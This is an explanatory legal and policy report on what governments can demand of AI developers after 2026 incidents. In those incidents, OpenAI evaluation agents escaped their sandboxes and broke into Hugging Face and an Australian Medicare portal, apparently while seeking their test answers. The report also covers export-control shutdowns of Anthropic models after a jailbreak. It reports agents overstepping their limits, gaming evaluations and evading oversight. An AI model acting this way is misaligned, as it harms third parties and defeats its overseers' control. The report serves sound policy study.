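# What governments may demand of a private AI developer after its system escapes control: testing, monitoring and shutdown

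## What happened in 2026, and what do governments now want from developers?

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. An escape is an event in which an AI system acts outside the environment or authority its developer set for it, and several happened in 2026. Governments have since begun to ask developers for access to test their most capable systems, continuing oversight of how the firms build and run them, and an assurance that somebody can shut a system down. How much of this a government may demand of a private company depends on local law and on what each demand would involve technically.

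### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that keep its public products from high-risk cyber work, to measure the models' full ability. The evaluation involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release, and the research model did most of the damage. Both worked inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting the outside world.

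OpenAI's later technical report dates the agents' access to the public internet to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had detected the intrusion itself, removed the intruder and reported the incident to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose system it was.

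OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July, the day after a security alert set off an internal investigation. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned this when it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. By then, Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in had been public for four days.

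There had been earlier warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were getting internet access they should not have had. The people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what that activity meant, and the evaluations resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

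Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI requested the analysis and limited it to the events of 7–13 July. That period excludes the signs in late May and the detection on 19 July, which a regulator would probably most want an outsider to examine.

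### The Medicare portal

This escape led OpenAI to review its past training and evaluation runs, where it found an earlier one. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an agent had gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the agent had been assigned to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had trouble getting the figures and took actions that gave it access to non-public material. OpenAI's models also got into systems of three other Australian public bodies. The Medicare portal holds aggregate statistics, separate from individual claims, and OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

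The delay angered the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email about a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September.

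Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He complained of the late notice and said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had detected nothing, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That defence has some merit, since early accounts of a breach are often wrong, and this one seems to have been. The September email reported no evidence of access to credentials, but the account OpenAI gave at the end of the month, as Anews relays it, lists credentials among the things the model reached. OpenAI has since dropped the defence. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "it is better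 to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### Where an escaped agent runs

The agents that escaped control in July seem to have stayed on OpenAI's machines the whole time. Much of the argument about shutdown depends on understanding how a system can escape control without leaving its developer's machines.

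A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Running the weights to produce an output is called inference, and it takes a great deal of specialised hardware for the most capable models. A language model on its own produces only text. An agent is a model connected to tools. Ordinary software reads the model's output, carries out the command it contains (such as opening a page or running a program) and returns the result to the model as input for the next round of inference. An agent can therefore take thousands of actions on another company's servers while its model runs on the developer's hardware. Each further step requires more inference, so the agent stops if the developer stops inference, though any ordinary program it has already left running elsewhere may continue.

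OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July. It later said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. Those measures would have done little to stop a copy of the weights running on someone else's computers.

A hosted model runs on machines that a company controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Hugging Face tried both kinds in the same week to analyse the attack. It started with commercial hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure, where no provider could block the requests. An attacker could also run an open-weight model this way, and on 16 July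 Hugging Face did not know which kind of model was behind the attack.

One of the first facts a government needs to establish is which computers the escaped system is running on. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines whether American officials could cut the power to such a system. They think a power shutdown would be most wanted when the system is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware that somebody can identify. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, adds in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that some systems run on computers outside American jurisdiction.

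An escape also differs from a loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. The July case is hard to classify because the agents had regained internet access by 8 July despite the repairs OpenAI's security staff made after 5 July, but stopping the runs seems to have worked once the company understood what was happening.

### Testing, monitoring and shutdown

Testing, monitoring and shutdown are separate demands, though public debate tends to run them together. Testing covers what a system can do, monitoring covers what the system and its developer are actually doing, and shutdown covers whether anyone can stop the system. A panel of experts convened by Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, recommended all three on 18 November. Its proposals, listed in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*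 (2026), are for future state laws and do not yet bind anyone.

In the light form of testing, a company lets a government body try out a model before release, on terms the company has accepted. The United States had roughly this arrangement in the summer of 2026. An executive order of June allowed the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced systems before their release, and LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes a voluntary White House framework whose details the administration had still not published in September. In the heavy form, the law requires examination by an outside tester whom the developer does not choose and who may have access to the weights and internal records. The California panel leans toward the heavy form. It wants mandatory independent audits and licences for the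 auditors, and it asks the state to consider assigning auditors itself. One reason is that auditors now depend on the companies' goodwill. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that they work under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

A law that requires testing only before public release would not have covered the research model behind the July breach, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Testing can also be dangerous in itself, since the breach happened during a test.

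The lightest kind of monitoring is a duty to report incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the panel would cut that to 48 hours. In the Medicare case, about twelve weeks passed between the access and the email. For the first eight, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had noticed anything, so a reporting deadline would not have started. OpenAI had the incident on record for the last four, and under a 48-hour rule, if one had covered the case, the Australian government would have heard in mid-August.

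Heavier monitoring is meant to shorten that earlier period. Officials or an outside body would watch the system while it runs, using telemetry (records the system automatically sends about what it is doing) or inspectors with access to the company's logs. The panel's proposal that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development falls somewhere in between. It is not obvious that outsiders would do better than the company's own staff, some of whom saw the signs in May. Outsiders would have to recognise such signs and have enough authority to insist that someone act on them.

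In the light form of shutdown rules, governments ask developers to show that they can stop their own models in an emergency. One supporter of legislation, the head of an advocacy group, is quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* as saying that no law guarantees even this. In the heavy form, officials can compel a shutdown or carry one out. The California panel would let state officials order one when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The British government has for now rejected calls for a kill switch, Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

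The July incident offers only modest support for a compulsory shutdown power, because OpenAI stopped the runs voluntarily soon after it understood what was happening, and the delay came from not noticing sooner. But a single incident with a willing company is weak evidence about a developer that disputes the danger or a system that resists being stopped.

### Duty, order and direct control

People use "kill switch" for at least three legal arrangements, and which of them a proposal contains matters more than the name.

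- A duty binds the developer in advance. The law says, for example, that the company must keep a tested means of stopping its models, and the company builds it, operates it and decides when to use it. The government checks, and can impose penalties.
- An order comes from an official or a court at a particular moment and tells the developer to act. The developer's staff still carry it out, so they can point out a mistake or challenge the order, and they can also stall.
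- Under direct control the state acts by itself, for instance through a switch that officials can trigger without the developer's cooperation.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would combine a duty on developers with a government power to give orders, but the company would still operate the switch. The same three levels of government control apply to testing and monitoring. A developer may have a duty to test its models, it may be ordered to hand one over for testing, or officials may hold a copy of the weights and run the tests themselves. For monitoring, the levels would be a duty to report, an order to produce logs, and a live feed to a government office.

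A government order can have effects beyond its written terms. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two new models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. If the government controlled access directly, it would not need the company to carry out such an order, and the company would lose its chance to object. That possibility already worries governments whose citizens rely on American models. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a report that the US secretary of state had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch" on US technology.

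Five public bodies come up again and again in these disputes:

- The Department of Homeland Security is the US department that includes the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, and it would give the shutdown orders under the House bill.
- The Department of Commerce administers many US export controls, among them the ones it applied to Anthropic.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside Commerce, is the US government's AI testing body.
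- The AI Security Institute (AISI) is its British counterpart, and has tested the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol among other models.
- The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act against developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 of that law, as TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* summarises it, requires them to assess and reduce risks, protect the model and its infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents promptly.

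## What can the United States already order a developer to do?

No federal statute expressly lets an official order an AI company to shut a model down. Officials must rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as controlling exports or protecting consumers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's use of one of these laws caused two of the most capable AI models to go offline worldwide. That case is the best evidence so far of what officials can do under existing law.

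### The June order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Neither model escaped control, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one instance the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

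On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any export or transfer of either model to a foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter.

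The licence requirement did not apply to American customers, so Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving them. But an online service generally knows its users by an email address, a payment method and an approximate location, which cannot distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American one. Collecting proof of nationality from a very large customer base takes time, and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could have faced penalties for any foreign user it missed, so it disabled both models for everyone.

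Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no specifics about the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company argued that applying that standard to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

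The government gave a different account. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official attributed the order to Anthropic's "recklessness".

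Anthropic seems to have had the stronger technical argument. It reported that several less capable models, including some from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was judging its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026), and said that CAISI, the department's AI testing body, makes such assessments. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department acted against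 safeguards that its own testers considered strong.

A second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations, but only for Mythos 5. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick now judged the safeguards against diversion appropriate. Fortune (2026) reports that the department's spokesman described the two weeks as diligent work to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

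Anthropic had by then trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. It had also promised officials early access to future models and their safeguards. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute requires such approval. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, which is not a neutral observer because it represented a customer that sued over the order, points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and provided for no hearing or appeal.

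### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to specified buyers in China. This letter applied to every foreigner in the world. It cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries.

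The main legal difficulty is that Anthropic had not sent the model anywhere. Customers use it remotely, and the weights stay on servers the company controls. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the technology has not been released to a user who never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

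Commerce could reply that foreign access begins to resemble a transfer if users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a vast number of questions and training a new model on the answers. But that argument would be hard to reconcile with the regulations, which exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests instead that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology when they contain information needed to build something on the control list, such as tools for cyberattacks. He thinks the legal framework is at least plausible on its face. That theory fits a ban on particular dangerous outputs much better than a ban on all foreign use, but the letter named the models themselves.

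No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to vacate it. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again, and the next company to receive a letter will have to decide within hours whether to comply with an order that may be unlawful.

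### A trade power used as a shutdown power

The order's one great strength as an emergency measure was its speed. A single letter took two models away from every customer within hours. Kessler testified that the letter had not gone through the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence application receives, and that no such review was necessary. Skipping the review would be an advantage in a real emergency, but it also meant that nobody outside Commerce had to check the technical claim before customers lost access.

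The worldwide effect resulted largely from how Anthropic's accounts happened to work. A company that can verify nationality could respond to the next letter by cutting off only foreign nationals, so every developer now has a reason to build a system for verifying it. An export control also restricts only who may use a model, so the developer can keep running it. Anthropic kept testing Fable 5 during the suspension, which allowed it to develop and check the new filter.

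This makes the power a poor fit for the July breach, where no customer was using OpenAI's research model. An export letter to OpenAI would have barred its foreign employees from the model but left American staff free to continue the evaluation. It might even have made matters worse, because a control on the weights could, as Rozenshtein warns, shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government could argue that an agent acting on a server abroad is itself being exported, but that goes well beyond its June claim, which is already doubtful.

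### The executive order and its unpublished framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up assessments of frontier models before their release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order instructed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities within 60 days. The results determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier plan set this period at 90 days, according to Mondaq.

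Trump's AI executive order does not bind developers. An executive order directs federal agencies and can impose duties on a private company only where a statute allows it. This one also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. That disclaimer covers only the section that creates the voluntary process, so it does not affect any powers the Commerce Department has under export law.

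In practice, refusing may be harder than the text suggests. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that the industry was now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread. On 26 June, at officials' request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also mentions the request. Cooperating also protects a company less than it might expect. *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shown the government its model before release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch, but the export letter came three days later.

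An administration official said the voluntary framework was complete by 1 August, but the White House did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan advocacy group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and on 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices. The group is seeking the framework, the names of the participating companies and the government's legal authority for the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The executive order never defines a covered frontier model, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), so a developer cannot tell from the published text which of its models qualify.

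The government has a fair case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government worries about most. The case for keeping the procedure secret, including who decides and what follows from a bad result, seems much weaker. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The lawsuit can at most force the release of documents, so it will not settle whether the framework is lawful, and the government may withhold properly classified material and trade secrets.

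### Investigations and orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. In such an investigation the FTC can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and it can ask a court to enforce the demand. These powers give the federal government one of its stronger ways to learn the facts of an escape, including internal warnings that the company would rather not publish.

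The FTC needs longer to stop a practice, because it must either bring a case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction, and both routes require a violation of the law. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An escaped agent that exposes people's medical records might meet that standard, but one that reads a company's test data without evident harm to consumers probably would not.

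The FTC has already made companies destroy AI models, always through settlements. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures, after the FTC accused it of misleading those users. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar term in 2022 over an app that had gathered children's data without their parents' consent. In both cases the FTC reasoned that a company should not keep what it made from data it had no right to use. This reasoning is of little help after an escape, when the training data may be lawful and the complaint concerns what the model did.

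The 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, comes closer, because the FTC acted on careless use of an AI system and the remedy included something like a shutdown. The FTC alleged that the company's face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters and that the company had taken no reasonable steps to prevent this. Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and the algorithms derived from them, and to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. But it had stopped using the system years before, and it consented to the terms. A developer whose business depends on its main model would have strong reasons to contest such an order, and the case could last for years. The FTC is in a stronger position when a company is already bound by a settlement, because each violation can bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000.

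### Subpoenas, emergency powers and wartime production law

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses for legislation or oversight. If a company refuses to comply, the committee can seek a contempt prosecution, which depends on the Justice Department, or ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The committee cannot order the company to change or stop a product. Subpoenas are therefore useful for reconstructing an escape months later and for drafting legislation that might deal with future escapes.

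The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions and freeze property after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad, and the power covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Sanctions under the act already restrict the sale of some cloud services to Russia, so the act deals with remote computing more directly than export law does. It would still be poorly suited to use against an American company whose own system has escaped in the United States. The Harvard Law Review essay also notes that the act exempts "informational materials", which might include what a language model writes. The president could more plausibly use the act to stop a developer from dealing with a hostile foreign customer than to make it turn off a model.

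Another candidate is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers'. It also lets the government collect information about industry. President Biden used the act in an October 2023 order that required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could try again, and the act seems best suited to mandatory reporting. Using it to halt a model would require arguing that the power to allocate computing facilities includes a power to keep them away from a particular program. The wording is broad enough for a government lawyer to make that argument, but the act is meant to get things produced, and a court might well find the reading too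 far from that purpose.

### Going to court

An injunction is the most direct way to make an unwilling developer stop. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in urgent cases can do so before hearing the other side. The judge can punish disobedience as contempt. The order can also be narrow enough to stop, for example, one evaluation without affecting the company's other products.

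However, a judge can act only on a legal claim, and danger alone is not one. To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge also weighs the harm to the other side and the public interest. The obvious statute for a break-in is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which hacking victims can sue for damages and an injunction, but most of its relevant provisions apply only to intentional or knowing acts. OpenAI's staff did not intend to enter Hugging Face's systems, and it is unsettled whether a court would treat an agent's choices as its developer's intent. Negligence fits the facts better, but it usually leads to compensation after the harm has happened. Prosecutors who suspect a crime can get a warrant to seize computers as evidence if they have probable cause, but such a warrant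 is poorly suited to stopping a model that may be running across thousands of processors in several places.

States can also sue, and California brought a case against OpenAI in November 2026. The remedies depend on the statutes a state invokes. California usually challenges business practices under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to issue injunctions and impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. The state can also base a claim under this law on breaches of other laws, which could include its reporting rules for AI developers. An injunction could in principle require a company to change how it contains its agents, and a court could supervise compliance for years. But OpenAI's obligations change only if a judge grants an order or the company settles, and it can contest both the facts and, on constitutional grounds, the remedy.

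### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the signatories agreed to maintain internal controls over their AI systems, use an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump described the accord as "morally binding".

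The accord has no legal force of its own because Congress did not pass it. It creates no offence or penalty, and it gives no agency the power to inspect the companies or order them to keep their commitments. A company can withdraw without breaking any law. The accord also leaves the hardest decision, what to do when an auditor reports weak controls, to the company.

Such a promise can have legal consequences indirectly. If a company falsely tells the public that an outside auditor checks its systems, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The claim would have to be false or misleading and matter to consumers, and vague promises are hard to prove false. A company that openly abandoned the accord would probably be safe from this charge.

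### What no federal power clearly allows

If OpenAI had disputed the danger on 19 July and kept the evaluation running, no federal official would have had clear authority to order it to stop inference that evening. The Commerce Department could have restricted foreigners' access, but the agents would have kept running. The Justice Department could have looked for a judge willing to accept a new reading of the hacking law. That might have worked if Hugging Face had been able to identify whose agents were attacking it, but at that point it could not.

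Federal powers are at least as limited before an emergency. No current federal law clearly requires a developer to keep a tested way to shut down its models, or to submit a model for government testing before using it internally. Officials cannot demand a model's weights just to examine the model themselves, and they have no express authority to operate a developer's shutdown controls or install their own.

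## What can the European Union, Britain and Australia already order?

Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, an express power that American officials lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company that refuses. But the power concerns a model's availability on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. Britain and Australia have no comparable law for AI models and would have to rely on general emergency powers or the company's cooperation.

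### Reporting the escape

The Act's first requirement after an escape applies to the developer. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

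The harder issue is which incidents count. According to the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An agent that breaks into a server and copies the answers to a test may cause none of these.

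Commission officials said that OpenAI told them about the Hugging Face breach before it became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They said Anthropic also briefed them before it became public that its models had got into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. But a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers made that incident public in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. It also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised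 discussion forum.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the reporting duty narrowly, and the wording leaves some room for that. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This is a weakness in the law, because a duty that begins at serious harm doesn't cover near misses, such as the warning signs before July.

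### From an alert to an evaluation

The Commission can act without waiting for the developer. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to possible EU-wide risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Article 90 allows this "qualified alert" when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert gives officials a reason to investigate but does not oblige the company to do anything.

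Article 91 also lets the Commission request the safety documents that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. It does not have to suspect a violation first. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

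Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself on two grounds, though it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can check compliance "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient", or it can act "to investigate systemic risks at Union level", in particular after an alert from the panel. After a serious escape, it could use the second ground to evaluate the model without first requesting information.

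Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may include every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but must consider any contracts they had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. That protects the secrecy of the tests, but the developer would have fewer records for working out what happened if something went wrong during one.

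The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. No American agency has a comparable right to examine a model.

### Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

Article 93 contains the measures closest to a shutdown. The Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", require a developer to take steps to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand risk reduction only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. The text does not attach that condition to restriction or recall, although those measures are harsher. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

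For a hosted model, a recall would in practice mean that the developer had to cut off European customers. In the terms used earlier, this is a power to give orders, without direct control. A recall would not necessarily stop inference. The developer could keep running the model internally or for customers elsewhere, and an agent running in an American data centre could keep acting on European servers. If the developer had published the weights, it could stop distributing them but could not retrieve copies others had already downloaded.

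The procedural rules also let the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures on grounds of urgency before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a violation. A developer that had followed every rule and still lost control of a model could argue that the second condition was not met. It could also question the rule's legal basis, because the Commission adopted the rules under two provisions that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings that may lead to fines. A power to bar a model from the market arguably goes beyond such details.

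Developers have more procedural protection in the EU than Anthropic had in June, when it had about 90 minutes to comply with the American export order. Article 94 gives them the rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance. These include the right to be told the reasons for a measure and, normally, to have at least ten working days to comment before it takes effect, though in urgent cases officials can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and, on request, give access to the file. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

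Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a measure under Article 93 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Such a fine is a serious threat, but it arrives months or years later and cannot itself stop a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of the arrangement, because without reliable facts the AI Office cannot tell whether a developer is complying.

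### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The July breach came from an internal test that included an unreleased research model. Lawyers quoted in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) say the exemption puts such testing outside the Act. A Commission official disagrees, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market, according to a Euronews report relayed in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

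The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. That definition describes a planned trial much better than an accident, even one that puts an agent on another company's live servers.

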